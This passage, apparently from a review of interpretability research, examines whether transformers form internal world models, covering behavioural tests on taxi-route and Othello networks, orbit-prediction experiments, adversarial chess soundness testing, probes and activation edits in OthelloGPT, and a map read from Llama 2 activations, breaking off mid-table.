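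A network could compress its beliefs by storing independent facts separately. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations, but twenty probabilities are enough to describe a belief about them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on artificial sources keep the sources' independent parts in separate subspaces of the residual stream. Early in training, they tended towards this arrangement even when the parts were not quite independent.

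Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of internal features whose activity could be described as a mixture of three or four extremes. In five of these groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did, at least for some inputs. One of the five, which seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, also scored highest when Levinson used it to steer the model. But its mixture predicted better than single features only near the extremes, not in the intermediate cases where a belief state should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

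Even if a language model were confirmed to have a belief state, that state would not necessarily be confidence in an answer. The hidden states in these experiments belong to the source of the sequence, and for ordinary text the source includes the writer. If a model is continuing an essay by someone who thinks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, an ideal predictor would become more certain of the writer's opinion with every paragraph, and therefore expect more strongly that the next sentence will repeat the mistake.

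## Testing for a world model by behaviour alone

The streets available at a given corner in Manhattan are the same whichever way you came. A network with a model of the city should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they don't. Researchers can check this from the outputs alone, so they don't have to guess how the network stores the state or choose a function that reads it, which Li and colleagues' definition requires.

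### Why legal moves are not enough

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into tests for worlds that are deterministic finite automata. Such a world has a finite number of states, and fixed rules determine which tokens each state allows and which state comes next. Street maps and many board games are examples.

An obvious test is to count how often the network's next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network that allows exactly the legal tokens after every history has recovered the automaton. But a network that nearly always produces a legal token may have recovered none of it. In their example, a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop disks until all seven columns are full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions,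 because a column is rarely full.

Two positions in this game can allow the same moves for a long time before a column fills up in one of them. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, one allows some continuation that the other forbids. A good test therefore has to check continuations longer than one token.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on the theorem. For the compression test, they take two histories that lead to the same state, let the network generate 30 continuations of the first, and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, normally 1%. If it rejects even one continuation, it fails on that pair. For the distinction test, they take histories that lead to different states and find the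 shortest continuations that only one of the states allows. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after one history but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's behaviour that match real differences between the states. The random Connect Four program passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is 0.

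### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a compass direction for every move, such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

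All three networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. The networks did worse on the other tests. In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
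|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a false street only when the network made an illegal turn. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random slips. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

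The compression score depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the random-walk network scored 0.16. With 0.01%, it scored 0.79 and still distinguished different states almost perfectly. With 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted too many illegal continuations. No threshold gave a perfect result on both tests, but the 0.50 in the table is partly due to the threshold chosen.

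The amount of training matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that performance on the random walks was still improving after one pass through the data, the point at which the original study stopped training. An ordinary transformer trained for six passes scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes that had random detours on 75% of turns. A transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and completed 95% of the routes.

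### A faithful map behind the failures

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found the map that its behaviour had seemed to rule out. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. On new rides, the resulting vectors identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

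They then tested whether the network uses this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its true position and added the vector for a different intersection, also one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the substituted intersection. It never did so without the edit, and vectors for random intersections produced that move 8% of the time. The network also represents how streets connect intersections. When the researchers added an intersection's vector and supplied a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of tested streets.

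Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to how the network stores its map. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections occupy a small part of the residual stream, so they overlap. Late in a long ride with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the vector for another intersection can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at its true position. Such situations are rare in training, where rides started a median of 9 moves from the destination, but the rides used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. The original control doesn't rule out this explanation, because it altered directions at random, whereas on this account the network applies a correct map in the wrong place.

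The compression failures have the same source. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of histories, and the network failed the test on 94 of them. In all 146 pairs, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both histories. The network had therefore represented the two histories as leading to the same place, and it made its errors during the continuation. When the researchers added the vector for the true position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The repair was only partial, so a weak position signal may not be the whole explanation.

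The conclusion drawn from behaviour is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. The same method identified the taxi's position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other. Vafa and colleagues' probes had found the position in more than 90% of cases in these networks, so the size of the deficit depends on how one reads the activations and counts successes. Still, the networks that did worst on the behavioural tests also had the poorest internal maps.

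### The inductive bias probe

A network could also do well on its training task without learning anything it can reuse. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how networks generalise from a few examples of a new task. Many rules fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. A network that has learned to track an Othello board should tend to settle on rules about the board.

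Their inductive bias probe, which is a behavioural test and not a classifier trained on activations, has five steps when the world has a finite number of states:

1. Choose a world model to test, meaning a function φ that assigns a state to every input.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 labelled inputs.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
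5. Repeat this with 100 datasets and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Two scores summarise the comparison. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and let E be the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. The first score measures whether the network respects states, and the second whether it distinguishes them:

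R-IB = E( 1[m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)] | φ(x_i) = φ(x_j) )

D-IB = 1 − E( 1[m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)] | φ(x_i) ≠ φ(x_j) )

Suppose there are four taxi routes. Routes 1 and 2 end at corner A, and routes 3 and 4 end at corner B. Routes 1 and 3 finish with a left turn, and routes 2 and 4 with a right turn. Four datasets cover every way of labelling the two corners. The table shows what three imaginary networks predict for routes 1 to 4, in that order.

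| Labels of A and B | Network that uses the corner | Network that uses the last turn | Network that treats all routes alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| *R-IB* | *1* | *0.5* | *1* |
| *D-IB* | *0.5* | *0.25* | *0* |

The third network has a perfect R-IB because it never separates two routes to the same corner, but it has a D-IB of 0 because it never separates the corners either. Even the ideal network has a D-IB of 0.5, since the corners share a label in half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

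On this scale, a transformer trained on Othello games had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62, although its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that such networks generalise from the set of legal moves rather than from the board itself.

These scores may not measure what the network has learned about the board. A transformer with no Othello training did at least as well, with an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Training on Othello had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect. Vafa and colleagues do report that better probe scores correlated with better transfer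 to such tasks across the networks they tested. The scores also depend on dataset size. With 10 examples instead of 500, the trained transformer's R-IB was 0.86 instead of 0.58, but its D-IB was 0.36 instead of 0.85.

Fine-tuning could produce a poor score even if the network represents the board. A hundred random labels fit many rules, and fine-tuning tends to find one that needs only small changes to the weights. If the set of legal moves affects the activations more than the details of the board do, a rule about legal moves will be easier to find. The random-walk taxi network shows that a network can have a faithful map even though its vectors for intersections with the same legal moves tend to be similar. The probe therefore measures which features a network reuses most readily. This matters to anyone who wants to adapt the network, but a feature that it doesn't reuse may still be there.

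### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of force that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a network would make the same step from orbits to a general law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

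They then applied a version of the probe for numerical outputs. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They therefore fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

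A further test used the force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of this force and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that looked up the most similar known cases, using the true state, led to the correct law in all five samples.

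A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network can't infer it from the positions, but the force is proportional to that mass. The network may therefore have lacked the information it needed. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the masses can be inferred from the movements. The formula was still wrong, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

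### Three changes that produced a Newtonian network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the experiment caused this failure. They changed three things.

The first was the format of the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, with a random starting vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at the start of training than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear function to read the coordinates from the published network's token vectors, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blur. A network that can't locate a planet accurately will struggle to calculate its distance from the sun. Liu and colleagues gave their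 networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that it worked less well, perhaps because small errors grow quickly when a network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted orbits better than those that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

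The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration depends on the force, so two past positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find which quantities each kind of network represented.

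| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the short view was closer to Newton's theory, and the one with the long view was closer to Kepler's. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so a test of accuracy alone would have favoured the network closer to the less general theory.

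This is good evidence that the original failure does not reflect a limit of transformers in general. A transformer did represent the force once the researchers changed the input format, the training noise and the length of the context, and none of these changes supplied the law of gravity. But limiting the context to two positions strongly steers the model towards representing the force, because it removes the data that the rival method needs.

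The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues gave every system the same sun and strength of gravity, so their networks never had to infer a mass. They judged success by linear probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues judged it by what the network did after fine-tuning. By the formula above, the horizontal and vertical parts of the force are roughly weighted sums of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts, so a linear probe could find them even if the network had no separate variable for force. That would not explain why the overall strength of the force was equally easy to read. Nobody has yet shown that the Newtonian network would pass the inductive bias probe.

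The Keplerian network also shows that a test's result can depend heavily on which world model the researchers choose to test. If the strength of gravity is fixed, a planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. But something simple in one description can be complicated in the other, as with the hidden switches in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. A network with an excellent model of ellipses could therefore do badly on tasks that are simple only in Newton's terms. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only for a world model specified in advance.

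### Chess opponents that look for mistakes

The taxi detours were random or unlikely turns, which may miss a network's weakest points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for those points deliberately. They call a network sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single illegal move shows that a network is not sound, and the test needs no probability threshold.

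Researchers trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. A program then played White against each network, making only legal moves and trying to get an illegal move in reply. The most effective version of the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

None of the networks was sound. One, trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games, made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. But the program forced it into an illegal move in 97% of 1,000 games, and playing random legal moves was enough to cause one in 67%.

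A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer, because the same program succeeded in just under 40% of games against it. But the program's success rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed sound because it predicts moves that are good, not just legal, which keeps its games close to positions in its training data.

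Soundness is a demanding standard. A chess player who makes an illegal move late in an exhausting game still knows the rules, and the taxi network made illegal turns despite its faithful map. Many of the chess networks failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract representation of the board, since such a representation would not depend on the game's length. A network may also represent the board but be unable to update it at token positions it has never encountered.

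Balogh and Jelasity also looked for evidence inside the networks, using a version of the attack in which the program chose moves that made a linear probe decode the board incorrectly. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this worked in only 54% of games. Only 14% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. In the other cases, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, and the network played it anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probe decodes has little influence on the choice of move. However, they probed only the last layer, and a network could use a representation of the board in earlier layers.

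### When a network passes

Some networks pass these tests. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello transformers that another team had trained. The one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, and it completed 99% of games legally even when random legal moves replaced half of its own. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and completed only 1% of games under the same conditions. As with the taxi routes, varied, aimless data led to more coherent behaviour than expert data. One likely reason is that experts avoid bad moves, so their games give a network little evidence about which bad moves are legal.

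Even a perfect score would not show how the network produces its moves. A stored table of every tic-tac-toe position would pass both the compression test and the distinction test. Othello has far too many positions for a table, so the first transformer must calculate something about the game, but it could do so with the kind of "bag of heuristics" that Mitchell describes. Researchers have to examine the transformer's activations to show that it represents the board and bases its moves on that representation.

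## Board-game networks: reading and editing the internal board

Othello is convenient for testing the internal-state reading of "world model" because anyone can work out the correct board from the list of moves. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out who owns each square now requires tracking the flips as well as who played where.

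### A network trained only on moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Three of the team, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the formal definition of a world model. The network has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting vector, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

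Memorised games can't explain the low error rate. The researchers trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the activations encoded the board, the researchers then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than their 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, were wrong about only 1.7%.

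*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a probe this flexible might have worked out the board itself, by applying the rules of Othello to a list of moves held in the activations. The researchers had a partial answer. When they trained the same non-linear probes on an untrained network, the probes got about 25% of squares wrong. An untrained network's activations also contain some information about the moves, and the probes couldn't turn that into a board. But training might have made the information easier for a probe to use without the network computing the board.

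### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by changing the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, linear probes on the same network classified 91% of squares correctly in the first layer and up to 99.6% in a later one. The first-layer figure is less impressive because many discs still belong to whoever played them, but the rest of the accuracy requires keeping track of flips.

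The new labels also explain why the old linear probes failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its colour is therefore the exclusive-or of two facts, which no weighted sum can compute. A probe that separated empty squares from occupied ones and assigned colours at random would be right about 75% of the time, since roughly half the squares are empty over a game. Nanda and colleagues measured almost exactly this accuracy for linear black-and-white probes. The non-linear probes therefore did some of the computation themselves, but probably only the small step of converting "mine" and "yours" to colours.

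*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess networks also succeed when pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" and fail when they are labelled white and black. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the "mine" and "yours" labels work even for a single-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

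### How an edit works

A probe can show that the activations encode the board, but not that the network uses that information. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* illustrates the difference with a crow outside a window that hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves itself. One day the players find seeds on the windowsill, arranged like the current board. To test whether the crow relies on the seeds, they can rearrange them and see whether it calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

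The equivalent for a network is to edit its activations. Suppose it is Black's turn, and row 3 contains only a white disc on E3 and a black disc on F3. Black can play D3 because that would trap the white disc between two black ones. If F3 were white, D3 would be illegal unless it trapped discs along another line. Without changing the list of moves, the researchers edit the activations until the probe's output for F3 changes from black to white. If the network uses this internal board, the probability it assigns to D3 should drop.

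Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent, a series of small changes to the activations, each chosen to bring the probe's report closer to the target board. They had to repeat this in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from information at earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues needed only an addition:

x′ = x + α · p

Here x is the residual stream vector, p is the probe's direction for a state such as "F3 is yours", and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit adds αp to x in every layer.

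The researchers scored each edit by taking the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They then added the number of illegal moves in that set to the number of legal moves missing from it.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, boards that can't occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
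| Adding a vector to flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a vector to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is especially strong evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to its boards. The network can't have learned which moves usually follow them, yet its predictions matched the legal moves almost perfectly. Gradient descent through a flexible probe might find an odd change that happens to alter the output. The vector edits address this concern because each vector comes from a linear probe trained only to read one square.

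By the formal definition, then, this network has a causal world model of the board. The world model is also emergent, because the network outputs only next-move probabilities, and different boards can allow the same moves. About 60 logits can't determine 512 activations, so the earlier concern that a language model's logits determine its whole final vector doesn't apply here.

The result depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games between human players. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and non-linear probes were wrong about at least 9% of squares. This network later scored 0.00 on Vafa and colleagues' compression test, so its weaker internal board was accompanied by less coherent behaviour.

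### Chess, with human players

A network can encode the board even when it is trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, more than 100 times as many games as the Othello championship set, to predict each game's written record one character at a time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the larger, 50-million-parameter network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network.

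To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without the piece, usually because it tried to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit was less precise than in Othello, since deleting one pawn also made the internal record of the other pawns less distinct.

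The activations also carried information about the players' skill. A linear probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network. Karvonen then added a vector for skill to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, the rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the vector cut it to 11.9%. One explanation is that random moves look like the play of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. Its ordinary play would then understate its ability, because its task is to predict the players' moves rather than to win.

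### A bag of heuristics

None of these experiments shows how the Othello network works out the board. A person would update the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer can't do this for a 60-move game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need about as many layers as moves. It has to work out the whole board from the full list of moves in a few parallel steps.

In 2024, researchers examined individual neurons to find out how. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarise and extend their findings. One neuron in the second layer follows this rule:

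*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

The rule makes sense because the opponent has just played A4, probably to trap the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But A4 might have been legal because of a diagonal instead, in which case the discs in the row did not flip and the rule may give the wrong answer. Other neurons then have to correct the error, and the internal board does fluctuate in the early layers before it settles. The rule also applies only to these squares, so this neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern one row down. The 2024 team's best guess was that the network contains many such rules and no single general procedure, though they could not rule out such a procedure.

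Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activation. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move then lost over 90% of its probability in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do roughly what their rules describe, but something else in the network must also support these moves, since most of them did not lose that much probability.

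Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of such alternatives. In the second half of a game, the network often works out the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the complete board. By then, most of the few empty squares may be legal moves, so simple shortcuts work well. But the internal board still matters at this stage, because editing it cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

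### Do the rules replace the world model?

Changing one square's state in the activations changes the whole set of predicted moves to fit the new board. This is hard to explain unless many rules write to a shared board and many others read from it. A set of rules could replace a world model if each went straight from past moves to the next one, but then the network would have no common record of the board to edit. The end-game shortcuts may bypass the board to some extent, but the other rules seem to be how the network computes and uses it.

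Singh and colleagues found further support for this by testing whether a network contains two copies of the board, one that a probe finds and another that later layers use. They trained probes on one layer, removed the directions the probes had found, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options. That layer therefore has no second copy that a linear probe can read, though it could still have a non-linear copy.

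The network therefore still meets the formal definition, which doesn't depend on how the network computes the board. Freeborn also treats it as having an internal model of the game. Mitchell's doubts about abstraction remain, because nobody has found a component that represents the general rule "trapped discs flip" and applies it wherever needed. On Andreas's scale, the evidence shows a map of the current position, but not a simulator that would work under new conditions.

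The long list of local rules does not prove that the network found a crude solution. Even a tidy Othello program repeats the same local check for every square and direction, and a network that performs all the checks at once needs separate neurons for them. Rules that differ between squares for no good reason, or that fail in rare positions, would show a lack of abstraction. Such failures may cause the network's occasional illegal moves, but no one has shown this yet.

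### Two sets of rules in one network

A language model learns from text about many different situations, whereas the Othello network learned only one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, therefore trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** only the two outermost trapped discs in a line flip.
- **DelFlank:** trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
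- **Iago:** the rules are those of Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

The networks used much the same internal board for every game. Vectors from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip and DelFlank almost as well as vectors from those games' own probes. The Othello and Iago vectors had a similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after the best rotation, which turns one whole set without changing its shape. Random vectors reached 0.68 after the same step. The arrangement of the board in the activations therefore doesn't depend on which token stands for which square.

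Many sequences of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so a good predictor must estimate which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues calculated the correct probability of each game by Bayes' rule and trained linear probes to read it from the network. In the first four layers, the probes did no better than a probe that received only the list of moves, but from the fifth layer on they came within about 0.1 of the correct value on average. They also traced the parts of the network that compute this estimate and steered them. Without steering, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in Othello. Steering in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering in the other cut it to 1%.

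This is a small example of uncertainty as an internal state that affects behaviour. It is less clear that the estimate is emergent, because we can also read it from how the output divides probability between the two games' moves.

The network handled ambiguity differently when Othello was mixed with DelFlank. Sequences that fit both games are so rare after about 12 moves that training barely rewards handling them. On such sequences, probes recovered the Othello board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network tracks a second possible board only where its training data made that useful. All these results come from one small design trained on equal mixtures of two games, so they are weak evidence of how a model would handle hundreds of overlapping situations.

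### Squares and colours as separate parts

Ordinary linear probes treat "C3 is mine", "C3 is yours" and "C4 is mine" as three unrelated directions. There are 192 of these, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. A linear function turns the activations into a matrix B, and the score for square s in state c is

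score(s, c) = r_s · B · f_c

So the vector for C3 is the same whether the square is empty or occupied, and the vector for "mine" is the same on every square. This probe classified 99% of squares correctly with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes. When the researchers used a standard method to compress the ordinary probes to the same size, their accuracy fell to 85%. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors.

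The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, although the network had received the squares as unrelated tokens. Some of this pattern could come from the probe or from the kinds of boards that occur in Othello, so the researchers trained the same probe on artificial activations, with a random vector for every combination of square and state. The distance between two squares on the board explained 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors for the real network, and 24% for the artificial activations.

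The new probe is a restricted kind of linear probe, so it is a stricter test than the usual one. Its success makes it less likely that the probes are exploiting 192 separate coincidences. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores squares and colours separately. A compact description of the activations can be accurate even if no later layer uses its parts.

### Illegal moves leave a trace

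If the network represents the board and the legal moves, its activations might also show when a move is illegal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. The researchers took ordinary games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, and were 78% accurate when they also had to classify the kind of violation.

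A second detector, which needed no labelled examples, measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, because they tended to move unusually little around an illegal move. Its AUROC was 0.68, or 0.75 when the researchers first re-expressed the activations as a small number of active features. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a great deal.

On a second-order account, confidence requires a signal that responds to the network's own mistakes and that later computation uses. Cao and colleagues inserted most of the illegal moves themselves, so their main results concern errors in the input. The network also makes illegal moves of its own. When it generated 1,000 games by sampling from its output distribution, 11.5% contained an illegal move, far more than its 0.01% error rate suggests, because that rate counts only the most probable move. The researchers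 also leave open whether the signal affects what the network does next.

### From a known world to an unknown one

The Othello experiments refute the claim that training on next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. They don't show that any particular language model has a world model, and language mostly lacks the features that make Othello a good test.

In Othello, the board and the player to move determine the next legal moves. Researchers can calculate the correct board for every input, and the rules specify exactly how the predictions should change after an edit. For a real language model, according to The Gradient, we know at best a small part of the corresponding world. Nobody has a complete list of the things a novel or a legal argument is about, or a rule for how every later sentence should change if one of them were different.

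This makes negative results especially hard to interpret. Linear probes for black and white failed on a network whose board could be read almost perfectly with different labels. Guessing the right labels took someone who understood the game, and for most of what a language model reads about, there may be no obvious alternative to try. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

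Positive results are also harder to extend. The Othello network has 25 million parameters for one game with simple rules, and it was trained on random games, which covered the possible positions unusually well. Text is more like championship games, because people write it for a purpose, and the network trained on championship games had a less accurate internal board. Karvonen's chess results suggest that enough data can make up for this, at least in a game with fixed rules. With a language model, researchers have to test small parts of the world where people agree on the answers, such as the locations of cities, and a positive result applies only to those parts.

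## Reading places, facts and correctness from language-model activations

Researchers can check a probe's readings of cities' coordinates and historical figures' dates of death against reference works, much as they check an internal Othello board square by square.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the idea of a world model "as literally as possible" and tried to extract a map from Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of about 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear function from these activations to latitude and longitude, and tested it on places not used in the fitting. Five more datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, the deaths of historical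 figures, the release of songs, films and books, and newspaper headlines.

The table gives R² for the largest model. An R² of 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.91 | 0.93 |
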